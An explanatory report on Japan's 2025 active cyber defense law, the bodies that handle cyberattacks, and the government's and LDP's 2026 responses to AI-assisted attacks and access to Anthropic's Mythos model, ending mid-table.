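# How Japan's government and ruling party responded to the AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026

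## Who handles cyberattacks in Japan

In autumn 2026 intruders broke into the systems of dozens of Japanese companies and public bodies and took personal data. Officials believed that some attackers had begun to use AI. On October 1 the government gained new powers under active cyber defense, Japan's policy of detecting and stopping serious attacks before or while they cause harm. On October 9 it issued a warning about the need for strong passwords and up-to-date protection, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks*. On October 23 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) demanded that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set up a central command. She convened her ministers on October 26, and on November 6 they adopted an emergency package worth 10 billion yen ($63 million), according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package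 following a wave of attacks* (2026).

In autumn 2025, a year before the AI-assisted attacks, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment) struck the brewer Asahi and the office-supplies retailer Askul. Hashimoto (2026), an industry ministry official, writes in the overview *日本と世界のサイバーセキュリティの現状と経済産業省の施策について* that shipments stopped or ran at reduced volume for months. Yamamoto (2026) notes in *サイバー攻撃と複合的脅威*, a think-tank paper on cyberattacks, that data may also have leaked.

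A vulnerability is a weak point in software or its settings that lets an attacker break in, steal data or stop a system, which is roughly how the lawyer Watanabe (2026) explains it to compliance staff in *能動的サイバー防御法の全体像と上場会社の実務対応*. A patch is the software maker's repair for a vulnerability, and it protects users only once they install it. Unauthorized access means getting past a computer's access controls over a network, for instance with someone else's password or through a vulnerability. The *Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access* (1999) bans it in Japan. Zero trust is a network design that checks identity and permission at each request, even when the user or device is already inside the company's system.

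### Orders and advice

The state encourages most companies to maintain cybersecurity. Under the Basic Act on Cybersecurity (Japanese Law Translation's English text of *サイバーセキュリティ基本法*, 2014), businesses are to "endeavor independently and actively to ensure cybersecurity", and the state offers them consultation, information and advice. The same weak wording, "endeavor", applies to critical infrastructure operators (*juyo infura*), the broad group of essential-service providers covered by government cybersecurity standards.

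Stricter duties apply to a smaller group with a similar name, the core infrastructure operators (*kikan infura*). The government had designated 257 of them by July 31, 2025, in fifteen sectors such as power, water, finance and telecoms. These figures come from the main official guide to the system, the National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). Under the Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act of 2025, core operators must register certain important computers and report intrusions to the government. An operator that fails to report and then defies a corrective order faces a fine of up to 2 million yen (about $13,000), which is small for an electricity company.

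Brewing and office-supply sales are not among the fifteen sectors, so a repeat of the Asahi or Askul attack would not by itself trigger these duties. Supplying a core operator does not make a company subject to them either, according to Miyake's *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026).

Several bodies share the work of handling cyberattacks, and their power over private companies varies widely. The ministers' names below come from the Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* and, for defense, from Chen and Lan's (2026) Xinhua news agency report, *日本首相高市早苗改组内阁*.

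| Body | Responsible in October 2026 | Hold over a private company |
|---|---|---|
| National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) | Toshiharu Furukawa, cybersecurity minister | Advises, largely through other ministries |
| Police | Yasuhiro Hanashi, chair of the National Public Safety Commission | Can order whoever runs a computer used in an attack to act |
| Defense Ministry and Self-Defense Forces | Shinjiro Koizumi | Same power, under narrower conditions |
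| Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and its Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Ryosei Akazawa | Advise and assist; METI also receives compulsory reports from core operators in its sectors |
| Communications ministry | Hisayuki Fujii | Advises; receives compulsory reports from core operators in its sectors |
| Digital Agency | Toshiharu Furukawa, digital minister | Mainly handles the government's own systems |
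| Personal Information Protection Commission | Independent commission | Can order a company to correct its handling of personal data |

### The National Cybersecurity Office and its minister

The NCO belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, the staff that coordinates policy for the prime minister. It replaced an older center, NISC, in July 2025. According to Hashimoto, NISC had too little authority over private companies and too little ability to deal with major attacks directly, and the NCO has more power.

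The NCO coordinates, while the separate Cabinet Office works with companies and analyzes internet traffic data. The 2025 law gives most of its legal powers to the prime minister and the minister responsible for each industry, rather than to the NCO. For example, when a minister learns of a vulnerability in a product that core operators use, the minister responsible for the supplier's industry may request, but not order, a fix. Companies can choose whether to join the public-private council, the law's forum for sharing threat information.

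The October 9 warning also went out indirectly. The NCO sent its instructions to the ministries, which were to pass them on to local public bodies and companies. According to *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's record of an October 26 ministerial meeting, Takaichi told every minister to quickly collect information from victims in the industries they oversee and send it to the NCO. She stressed that this applied beyond core and critical infrastructure. The NCO therefore still depended on the ministries to learn what had happened to ordinary companies.

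Its political leadership was also new. The Prime Minister's Office's *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部* (2026) records Matsumoto as cybersecurity minister on July 31. At that day's meeting, Takaichi named three ministers to speed up preparations for October 1: Matsumoto, public safety chair Akama, and defense minister Koizumi. After the cabinet reshuffle of September 17, two weeks before the powers took effect, only Koizumi still had his post. Matsumoto's successor, Furukawa, has a large portfolio that also includes digital policy and AI strategy, which overlap with cybersecurity, as well as science and technology, space, oceans and intellectual property.

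### The police and the military

Police investigate computer crime and advise its victims, but since October 1 some officers have also been able to act against the computers behind an attack. According to the NCO's explainer, the head of the National Police Agency must have named the officer, and the officer must have found traffic or data linked to an attack or suspected attack. There must also be an urgent need to act because serious harm to life, health or property is otherwise likely. The officer can then order the computer's administrator, or others connected with it, to take protective steps over the network, or take those steps directly, for instance by stopping or deleting the attack program. This is called access and neutralization, and it normally needs advance approval from an independent committee.

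The police order goes to whoever runs the attacking computer. This could be an innocent Japanese firm whose server was hijacked, because attackers rarely use their own equipment and instead work through chains of hijacked machines. A firm whose customer data was stolen does not receive an order under this power to improve its defenses unless its own computers were also used in an attack.

The Self-Defense Forces can use the same powers in fewer situations. The prime minister may deploy them when a highly organized and planned attack from abroad hits important computers of the state, local governments, core infrastructure or certain defense companies. The attack must threaten serious damage to national security, the forces' special skills or information must be indispensable, and the National Public Safety Commission must have requested or agreed to the deployment. The forces then work jointly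 with the police. Separately, they may protect their own computers and those of US forces in Japan.

NLI Research Institute (2025) summarizes the order of response as police first and the military in an emergency. This is a fair summary if "emergency" includes serious attacks that fall short of an armed attack, which the policy behind the law covers.

### The ministries and the data regulator

METI's work with companies is mostly support. On October 26, Takaichi instructed Akazawa to expand advice desks for small businesses, send them information without waiting for them to ask, and widen a support service whose name means roughly "cybersecurity helpers". METI also works through IPA, a public agency with technical staff. Under the 2025 legislation, IPA can take on analysis and public alerts for the prime minister and survey how well critical infrastructure operators protect themselves, but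 these roles do not let it order a company to switch off a server.

The communications ministry has a similar role in telecoms (ten core operators on the 2025 list) and broadcasting (six). The ministry's role in cyber defense is growing because the new system uses data that passes through telecom networks. But the law gives the prime minister the power to obtain that data, and the independent committee must approve if the other party has not consented.

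The Digital Agency, headed by Digital Minister Furukawa, builds and runs shared government systems, so its role is mainly in attacks on the government itself. On October 26, Takaichi also gave Furukawa the leading role in a separate effort to have every ministry use advanced AI to check its own systems for vulnerabilities.

The Personal Information Protection Commission gets involved after a leak. Under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, a company must report serious leaks to the commission and tell the people affected. The commission can give guidance and then make a formal recommendation. If the company ignores the recommendation without good reason, the commission can order it to comply, and disobeying that order is an offense. For a retailer outside the fifteen core sectors, these powers are probably the most direct legal pressure any of these bodies can apply. But they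 concern how the company protects and handles personal data, and the commission does not try to find the attackers.

A company hit by a cyberattack can find it hard to know whom to call. The NCO's home page links to the cybersecurity pages of ten ministries and agencies. Takaichi seems to have seen the problem, because she asked for a system in which victims would get the necessary support whether they first contacted IPA, the police or another office.

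### How an LDP proposal reaches the cabinet

In October 2026, the LDP governed in coalition with the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin). In the September reshuffle, Hiroshi Nakatsuka became the first Ishin member to join the cabinet, as minister for regulatory reform. The cybersecurity posts stayed with LDP politicians.

The LDP has its own cyber policy body, the National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters. It sits under the party's Policy Research Council, where LDP lawmakers work out positions by subject. It is separate from the similarly named government body, the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs the government body, and all ministers are members.

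A proposal from the cyber strategy headquarters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) starts as a party document. The headquarters' chair then takes it to the prime minister, who is also president of the LDP. The chair, Masaaki Taira, did this on October 23, as Akinai (2026) reported in *自民サイバー戦略本部、高市首相に提言 官邸主導の「サイバー対処本部」設置を要求*. Fujii, the communications minister, responded the same day to the five points meant for his ministry, saying he would take them up through a study group and the ministry's budget request. At this stage, officials usually turn a party's proposals into spending plans, guidelines or draft laws. The cabinet must approve a government bill before it goes to the Diet, Japan's parliament, and only the Diet can pass it.

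None of this obliges a minister to accept anything, but a ministry that ignores the party's cyber specialists in October may need their support for a bill a few months later. By long custom, the government takes its bills through the LDP's Policy Research Council and General Council before the cabinet approves them. Taira also knows the subject from his time in government. A Cabinet Secretariat list of ministerial duties (2025) names him as cybersecurity minister in April 2025, while the Diet was considering the active cyber defense bills.

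It is harder to determine how much credit the party deserves for that law. The headquarters wrote in the Liberal Democratic Party's May 2026 proposal, *国家安全保障戦略等改定や日本成長戦略策定に向けた提言* (2026), that the LDP had led it. The NCO's official history instead traces the law from the 2022 National Security Strategy through a government panel of experts to the cabinet and the Diet. The two accounts are compatible, since official histories tend to leave out what happens inside a party.

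In its October proposal, the LDP asked the government to consider using data on domestic communications and to create a Cyber Response Headquarters (a provisional name) led from the prime minister's office. The Prime Minister's Office's record of the second ministerial meeting, *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026), shows that on November 6 Takaichi asked for a study of ways to let the NCO detect and analyze suspicious traffic to private companies, which is at least close to the first request. In her published remarks, she did not mention the new headquarters and made only a general call to keep studying longer-term questions of law and organization.

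## The 2025 law on active cyber defense

The cabinet made active cyber defense government policy on December 16, 2022, when it adopted a new National Security Strategy. Ministers aimed to handle cyberattacks at least as well as the major Western countries do. They wanted companies and the government to exchange more information about attacks, and planned to use telecom carriers' data to find servers that attackers were abusing. They also wanted the power to enter and disable those servers, where possible before a serious attack on the state or critical infrastructure.

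A panel of 17 experts took up the legal questions in June 2024. Kenichiro Sasae of the Japan Institute of International Affairs chaired it, and its members included law professors, security researchers, a vice president of the telecom company NTT and the president of the Yomiuri newspaper group. The panel delivered its report, *サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた提言* (2024), on November 29, and the legislation follows it closely. The cabinet approved two bills on February 7, 2025. The Diet debated them for just over 39 hours, the lower house made some amendments, and the upper house gave final approval on May 16.

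The main law, the Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act (Act No. 42 of 2025), contains the rules on company reports and on communications information, the data about internet traffic that the government may obtain and analyze. A companion law (Act No. 43) amends older statutes. It provides for access and neutralization through new articles in the statutes on the police and the Self-Defense Forces.

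The Diet passed the law on active cyber defense in May 2025, although some press reports date the legalization to October 2026. Several of the law's main powers took effect on October 1, 2026, a date the cabinet had chosen on March 17, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). The rules on communications information did not take effect that day.

### The case for new powers

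Officials relied heavily on two sets of numbers, both in the NCO's guide to the legislation. Sensors run by NICT, a state research institute, counted 63.2 billion attack-related packets (small units of data sent over the internet) in 2015 and 686.2 billion in 2024. The 2024 count equals roughly one attempt every 13 seconds against each IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet. Of the attack-related packets police observed in 2024, 99.4 percent came from foreign IP addresses. The Defense Ministry included the NICT chart in a public explainer, *どうして能動的サイバー防御が必要なの？* (2025), and NLI Research Institute traces the law's focus on attacks from abroad to the police figure.

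Neither number measures damage. A packet is closer to a check for a way in than to a successful break-in, and the police count includes packets sent to unused addresses. A foreign IP address identifies only the last in a chain of hijacked machines. According to the NCO's guide, investigators who begin with a source inside Japan usually end up at a machine abroad. The 99.4 percent figure is therefore good evidence that attackers use foreign machines, but weak evidence about how much harm reaches victims through hijacked machines in Japan.

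The guide supports the argument better with actual cases, listing the attacks that halted operations at an Osaka hospital in 2022 and the port of Nagoya in 2023, intrusions at the space agency JAXA from 2021 to 2024, and the theft of email from NISC, the NCO's predecessor, in 2023.

The panel also argued that existing police powers were poorly suited to preventing attacks. Police could intercept communications only to investigate a crime, and they needed a warrant specifying which ones. Before an attack there is no crime to investigate, and usually nobody knows which communications to specify. Disabling a server raised a similar problem, because an investigation that starts after the damage comes too late to prevent it. The panel added that the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Australia already had laws allowing their governments to use communications data for national security,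 and that the American and British governments had reported results against cyberattacks.

### Registering equipment

Core infrastructure operators must register the computers whose compromise could stop or degrade their essential systems. The panel's reason was that this information would help the government respond to new flaws. For example, if attackers start exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a VPN device, which connects remote staff to a company's network, the government can immediately warn the operators that use that model and press the manufacturer for a fix.

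The operator gives the product name and manufacturer to the minister for its sector, who passes them to the prime minister. For cloud services, the operator names the service and the provider. It has four months to register newly installed equipment. The deadline for equipment already in use on October 1, 2026, is March 31, 2027, so the register may have been incomplete during the autumn attacks.

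The duty covers more than the machines that run a power grid or a bank's accounts. The law firm Miyake lists internet-facing equipment, login systems, routers and storage for passwords or network settings among the equipment operators must consider. Operators decide for themselves which of the machines they use meet the legal definition, including machines another company owns. They need not register products custom-built for a single operator, and ministers can exempt common general-purpose products, but an attack on exempt equipment may still require a report.

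By July 1, 2026, the government had designated 258 core operators, one more than a year earlier. An amendment promulgated that June adds healthcare to the fifteen sectors, but it had not taken effect by mid-August. The government plans to designate advanced-treatment hospitals.

### Reporting incidents

Operators send their incident reports to the sector minister and the prime minister. The NCO handles the reports for the prime minister. Operators must also report some failed attacks. For example, they may have to report malware on certain important equipment even if security software removes it immediately.

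A joint order of the Cabinet Office and seven ministries (2026) sets the reporting deadlines. The operator must send a first report "promptly" and a full one within 30 days of becoming aware of the incident. In a draft guide published on July 15, 2026, the government interpreted "promptly" as three to five days for ransomware and most other incidents. For a DDoS attack, which floods a service with traffic until users cannot reach it, the first report is due as soon as possible.

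The reporting period starts when the operator becomes aware of a reportable event. Under the draft guide, this is when it can reasonably judge that such an event has happened, so an automatic alert is not enough. Miyake gives the example of a cloud provider that notices suspicious traffic on Monday and tells its customer on Thursday. If the customer becomes aware that day and takes the full five days to report, the government hears of the attack eight days after the provider noticed the traffic.

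The panel had written that an effective response requires collecting and sharing information within minutes or tens of minutes, and had suggested automating the reports. Three to five days gives a company time to find out what happened, but it is slow if the same attacker is already attacking another company.

The penalties are light. Besides the fine for defying a corrective order, the law sets a fine of up to 300,000 yen (about $1,900) for withholding documents the government has requested or submitting false ones.

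### The public-private council

Through the council, the government is supposed to share information with members in return. The prime minister sets it up with the heads of the relevant ministries, and its members can include core operators, technology suppliers and other users of important computers. It replaces the older Cybersecurity Council. Members may have to supply information on request, and they must keep what they learn secret. Leaking or misusing that information carries up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen.

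In exchange, the government can share analysis containing secrets with council members, after removing the communications information. Its public warnings leave out both the secrets and the communications information. The panel thought executives should also learn who was behind an attack and why, since lists of suspicious IP addresses are not enough to detect skilled intruders.

### Which communications the law covers

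The law sorts internet traffic by where it starts and ends, judging from IP addresses.

| Traffic | Can the government analyze it under an agreement? | Can it do so without an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| From one foreign country to another, passing through Japan | No | Yes, for up to six months at a time |
| From abroad into Japan | Yes | Yes, for up to three months at a time |
| From Japan to a foreign country | No | Yes, for up to three months at a time |
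| Starting and ending inside Japan | No | No |

The exclusion of domestic traffic matters most when an attacker abroad has hijacked a server in Japan. Suppose the attacker uses a hijacked server in Osaka to break into a company in Tokyo. The law covers the attacker's commands to Osaka because they come from abroad, but the attack traffic from Osaka to Tokyo is domestic, so the government cannot analyze it under this law even if the Tokyo company asks.

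Whether a message counts as foreign-related depends on the location of the machines that handle it, not on the people at either end. Emails between two Tokyo residents count if they pass through a mail server in California, because they cross the border.

The text of the law does not support a March 2026 Jiji Press report that the government would also monitor "communications within Japan." Some domestic data may reach government equipment when a company hands over a copy of its traffic, but software must discard it before anyone sees it. But this exclusion of domestic data applies only to communications information. Core operators must report an attack wherever it came from, and the police can disable a server in Osaka as well as one overseas.

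### Obtaining communications information

The prime minister can sign an agreement with a core operator to receive a copy of the operator's traffic. The government then looks for attacks in the part that came from abroad and gives the operator the results. Either side can propose talks, and the other must take part unless it has a good reason to refuse, but neither has to sign. Other companies can make the same kind of agreement without any duty to negotiate. If a company cannot easily copy its traffic, its telecom carrier can do so, and the carrier then signs the agreement too.

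The government promised in its basic policy of December 2025 not to treat companies worse for declining. KDDI Research (2026), the research arm of a large telecom carrier, quotes this promise in its briefing *我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向*. The promise is useful because a company might hesitate to refuse a government that regulates it.

Without an agreement, the prime minister can have a carrier copy traffic to government equipment only with approval from the independent Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission. The conditions depend on the kind of traffic.

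Article 17 lets the government copy foreign-to-foreign traffic only when it faces an attack campaign that it does not understand well enough to prevent. It must also have grounds to suspect that particular telecom equipment carries related traffic, and other ways of finding out must be extremely difficult. It may copy no more than 30 percent of that equipment's transmission capacity. This is the broadest of the powers, because officials can use it before they know exactly what they are looking for. Japan is well placed to use it because, according to the NCO, nearly all trans-Pacific internet traffic passes through the country.

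For traffic into or out of Japan (Articles 32 and 33), the government needs a more definite lead, such as a particular foreign server or command that it suspects attackers of using. These articles have no 30 percent ceiling. The panel included outbound traffic because an infected computer in Japan may be sending signals to the attacker.

A carrier may refuse to cooperate only with good reason. The panel worried that customers might sue or publicly criticize carriers for handing over data, so it wanted the law to make clear that the government is responsible for the decision.

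### Filtering and analysis

An automatic filter processes the data that the carrier or company sends, and nobody may look at the data until this is finished. The filter keeps only machine data connected with the attack under investigation, and the government must immediately delete everything else.

Machine data means information that is not the substance of what people communicate. The NCO's guide classifies an email's time, IP addresses and sender's address as machine data. The subject line, the text and the names and contents of attachments are substance, as are internet phone calls and the words and pictures on a website. Computer commands also count as machine data, so the filter can keep more than the routing details people usually call metadata.

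The filter must use at least two search criteria, such as a suspicious IP address and a known attack command, for data from agreements and for foreign-to-foreign traffic. One criterion is enough for the other traffic that the government obtains without an agreement, where the commission has already approved a specific target.

Officials must then disguise details that could identify a person, such as the first part of an email address. They may restore those details if the analysis especially requires it. They can keep the filtered data for about two years, counted from the start of the next fiscal year, and can extend this period by up to two years at a time if they still need the data. They may use the data to prevent harm from cyberattacks, but not for ordinary criminal investigations.

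The Cabinet Office, which does the analysis on the prime minister's behalf, can borrow experts and computers from the Defense Ministry and other agencies. It may share filtered data with foreign governments that protect it to a similar standard. It can hire outside bodies to do any analysis except work on the filtered communications data. An official who improperly hands over a database of this information faces up to four years in prison.

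### Who supervises

The oversight commission has a chair and four members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The government needs the commission's approval to collect data without an agreement. It does not need approval for agreements, but must notify the commission of each one. The commission also inspects how agencies handle the data afterward and can demand disciplinary action against officials.

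When the commission finds a request justified, it must approve it "without delay". Whether its five members can examine highly technical requests both quickly and skeptically will depend a good deal on their staff. The panel accepted that the government could not publish everything about its methods and expected the commission to make up for the secrecy.

The commission also gives the Diet an annual outline of its work. The lower house amended the bill to specify what the reports must contain, including the number of requests and approvals for each kind of traffic and for access and neutralization. Lawmakers could use those figures to tell whether the commission ever rejects a government request, but not whether its approvals were right.

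### The secrecy of communications

Article 21 of Japan's constitution forbids violating the secrecy of communications. Courts interpreting Japan's telecom statute have held that secrecy also protects the names of the parties and the time of a communication, so the law's drafters could not avoid the Article 21 problem by leaving out the text of emails. The panel accepted that the constitution protects machine data too.

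The panel argued that the state may restrict the secrecy of communications by law where the public welfare requires it, as long as the restriction is necessary and reasonable. Many of the law's provisions exist to meet that test, including the requirement that other methods be inadequate, the automatic filter, the limits on use and the independent commission. Agreements rely instead on the consent of one party to the communication, but the panel still wanted independent supervision of them.

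The lower house also added Article 2-2, which requires officials to use their powers only to the minimum extent necessary and not to unduly restrict the secrecy of communications or other constitutional rights. The article states a principle but adds no procedure, so its effect will depend on how the commission and the courts apply it.

The drafters left out domestic traffic for the same reason. The panel found a particular need to analyze foreign-related traffic because most of the attackers' machines are abroad. It did not conclude that the constitution always rules out analyzing domestic traffic, and it warned against settling such questions in the abstract. It also expected that changes in attack methods might require new rules. That left room for the autumn 2026 proposals to extend the law, but anyone making them would have to show that the need had changed.

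### Access and neutralization

The panel modeled this power on the Police Duties Execution Act of 1948, which lets officers act on the spot against an immediate danger. It advised against a fixed list of permitted techniques because officers would have to adapt to what they found. The companion law (2025) accordingly adds Article 6-2 to the 1948 act and requires the designated officers to have the necessary knowledge and ability.

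The NCO's guide describes a typical operation. The officer logs in to the server remotely, for instance through a vulnerability. The one the attacker used is often still open. The officer then looks for the attack program and stops or deletes it, or changes the settings to lock the attacker out.

Several people have a say before that happens:

- The National Security Council, a group of senior ministers under the prime minister, sets the general policy.
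- The Cabinet Secretariat, under the cybersecurity minister, decides how to divide the work between the police and the Self-Defense Forces.
- The oversight commission approves the individual operation. If there is no time to ask, officers may act first and notify it promptly afterward, and it can then issue a recommendation.
- The head of the National Police Agency or of a prefectural police force directs the police officers. The defense minister directs the military.

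The police must leave the operation to officers of the National Police Agency itself unless there is good reason to believe that the server is in Japan. These officers, like the military, must first consult the foreign minister, who checks that the operation complies with international law.

Entering a server in another country may violate that country's sovereignty. The government's main justification is the doctrine of necessity, which allows a state to do something otherwise unlawful if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The panel thought necessity easier to invoke than countermeasures, which would require Japan to show that the other state had first broken international law. That would be hard if attackers had only hijacked a server there. But "the only way" is still a demanding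 standard, and the panel acknowledged that international law here is unsettled.

The panel wanted to give priority to attacks on the state, on critical infrastructure and on services that the Self-Defense Forces and US forces depend on. The conditions for police action are broader and include serious harm to anyone's property, so the police could in principle act against a server used to steal from an ordinary retailer. They would still need to show urgency. Deleting a program from the attacker's server also would not recover customer data already copied elsewhere.

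The panel asked the government to prepare for mistakes, such as officers disabling an unrelated server or leaving a hijacked one unusable for its owner. The law does not give companies the right to strike back themselves.

### What was in force on October 1, 2026

The law came into effect in stages. Some provisions took effect in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *General provisions of Act on Prevention of Damage Caused by Wrongful Acts* and *Cybersecurity governance provisions of Act on Development of Related Laws Accompanying Enforcement*. The oversight commission had to be set up within a year of the law's promulgation on May 23, 2025, and the security company Trend Micro (2026) confirms in *「能動的サイバー防御」で組織は何に備えるべきか* that it was in place before October.

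| Part of the legislation | Takes effect | In force on October 1, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| General principles, including the clause on secrecy of communications | July 1, 2025 | Yes |
| New government structure, with all ministers in the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters | July 1, 2025 | Yes |
| Oversight commission | By May 2026 | Yes |
| Equipment registration | October 1, 2026 | Yes, but operators had until March 31, 2027 to register existing equipment |
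| Incident reports | October 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Public-private council and requests to suppliers to fix vulnerabilities | October 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Access and neutralization | October 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Communications information, with or without an agreement | By November 23, 2027 | **No** |
| Government review of reporting and communications information | About three years after the communications rules start | **No** |

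The police and the military therefore received the power to disable attackers' servers up to 14 months before the government gains its main new means of finding them. The panel had called the analysis of communications information indispensable for mapping the machines behind an attack, and it thought access and neutralization would require more detailed observation than Japan had managed before. In October 2026 officers had to look for targets using existing sources, such as police investigations and tips from foreign governments, along with reports from companies.

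## April to September 2026: preparing for AI that finds software flaws

On April 7, 2026, while officials were preparing for the October 1 start of active cyber defense, the American AI company Anthropic announced a model that presented them with a more urgent problem. Anthropic rated the model, Claude Mythos Preview, above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and considered it too dangerous to release to the public.

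The company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to developers in major operating systems, browsers and other software, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research paper *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* (Nitta and Tanabe, 2026). Japanese banks, hospitals and ministries run much of the same software. Government sources told Kyodo News that this ability could help countries close security holes, but that attackers could misuse information about the flaws, according to VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI*. Prime Minister Takaichi asked Hisashi Matsumoto, then cybersecurity minister, to prepare countermeasures.

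Officials worried mostly about speed. They expected attackers with such a model to exploit flaws much sooner after finding them, and companies to face many flaws at once. A hospital that installs patches every three months already takes a risk, but the risk grows if attackers can exploit a new flaw within days.

### Access to the new models

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. It did so through Project Glasswing, whose members use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Japan's government was not among these first recipients. In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (2026), Tanabe suggests that restrictions like these may divide AI into two tiers.

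Japan could get some of the benefit without access to the model, because if Microsoft finds and repairs a flaw in its own product, Japanese customers get the patch too. But such patches don't fix software written for a single Japanese bank. Finance minister Satsuki Katayama raised this problem on June 2, in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). She said that only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves, and that others would need outside specialists. She added that Japanese institutions relatively often run systems on their own premises, so they and the vendors who built those systems needed to use the model themselves.

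Katayama negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos model with the US Treasury, even though Anthropic is a private company. On May 12 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told her to expect access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Three weeks later, on June 2, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. Katayama would not name the institutions, and said the government had paid nothing. OpenAI had already given Japan access to GPT-5.5, which she described as similarly capable, and work with it had begun.

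Katayama gave several reasons for starting with finance. Banks handle large volumes of instant transactions with the United States, and criminals attack them for money more often than they attack other targets for political or military reasons. Governments everywhere also license banks, which made it easier for two finance ministries to negotiate on their behalf. She said Japan had listed other sectors in the talks, but the government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had received access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Masaaki Taira, the chair of the LDP cyber headquarters, met Anthropic executives that week and urged the government to find a way to cover critical infrastructure generally.

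On June 12, ten days after Japan got access, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two newer models. Anthropic had released them on June 9, Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organizations and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards, to the public. It could not separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order showed how easily Washington could restrict Japan's access. Nitta and Tanabe thought it was most likely a one-off measure. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later.

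The immediate damage to Japan was probably limited. Nitta and Tanabe write that large Japanese banks working with Mythos Preview had to rethink their plans. But Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order did not affect any of its other models, which would include Mythos Preview. If so, the banks lost access to the successor for a few weeks but kept the model they already had.

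The longer-term problem was harder to dismiss, because the US government had stopped two models within days of their release without giving Anthropic a detailed reason. Nitta and Tanabe advised Japanese companies to use models from several suppliers and to plan for a political cutoff as they would for a disaster. They also questioned Japan's AI strategy. The plan the cabinet adopted in December 2025 supports Japanese foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other AI products on. But in practice it favors AI for robots and factories, where Japan has a better chance of competing. That is a sensible use of limited money, but it does little to replace an American model that finds software flaws.

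### The LDP's proposal of May 14

The LDP cyber headquarters finished its proposal while Katayama was still waiting for access. Its members wrote most of it with the coming revision of the National Security Strategy and the government's growth strategy in mind, and dealt with Mythos in an annex.

The party's proposal described state-backed hackers who break into critical infrastructure, steal information and work with criminal gangs. Some were reportedly preparing to disable infrastructure in a war. The proposal also cited the 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which it wrote was said to be partly intended to harm the British economy. It offered no evidence for that motive, and ransomware gangs usually want money. Still, the attack supports the proposal's wider point that damage to one manufacturer can spread through its suppliers. The proposal concluded that the line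 between peacetime and wartime no longer meant much in cybersecurity.

The lawmakers wrote that attackers could now use AI to automate most of the steps in an attack. They also cited a prediction that an open model as good as Mythos would appear within a few months. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer cannot choose who uses it. If the prediction was right, Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders only a few months' head start.

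The party's requests went well beyond AI:

- The government should carry out the 2025 law as planned, but adjust its orders and guidelines as needed instead of waiting for the formal review around 2030.
- It should build a secure cloud under Japanese control for sensitive government data, and settle how to buy and run it by the end of 2026.
- It should gather more intelligence about attackers and keep imposing costs on them, for instance by taking down their systems or publicly naming those responsible. The NCO would be the command center.
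- It should strengthen its monitoring of foreign disinformation and work more closely with online platforms.
- It should protect important sectors beyond core infrastructure, and help local governments, small businesses, hospitals and universities share staff and expertise.

In May, then, the party was still content to have the NCO in command, rather than the new headquarters it wanted by October.

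For the AI threat, the annex proposed starting with banks, for the same reasons Katayama gave, and then extending the arrangements to other infrastructure. The Financial Services Agency had just set up a public-private group for finance, which people in the party called the "Japanese Project Glasswing". The lawmakers wanted the group to have a specialist section with members from the IT industry and online finance. They also wanted a project to secure access for the state to Mythos and later models, including early previews.

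### Project YATA-Shield

The government adopted its own package on May 18, four days after the party's proposal. Officials from the NCO, the police, the Financial Services Agency, the Digital Agency and the Defense Ministry approved it at the first meeting on AI and cyberattacks. Takaichi had told ministers the week before to produce measures quickly, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

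The name comes from "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and from the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror in Japanese tradition. The NCO explains that a mirror reflects accurately, and that Japan must see the threat correctly to defend against it. The package is based on the assumption that better AI will help both defenders and attackers. Software makers can use it to find and repair flaws sooner, although their customers will then have more patches to install. Attackers can use it to strike faster and at more targets. Because Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their strongest cyber models, Japan also had to arrange access for its defenders.

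The NCO's outline, reproduced in the health ministry's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, contains nine measures. They closely match the tasks in the LDP's annex, which also names the bodies that should carry them out.

| Purpose | Measure in Project YATA-Shield | Bodies the LDP named for the matching task |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws | Work more closely with foreign governments and large technology companies | NCO and relevant ministries |
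| Finding and fixing flaws | Issue warnings to software vendors | METI, NCO |
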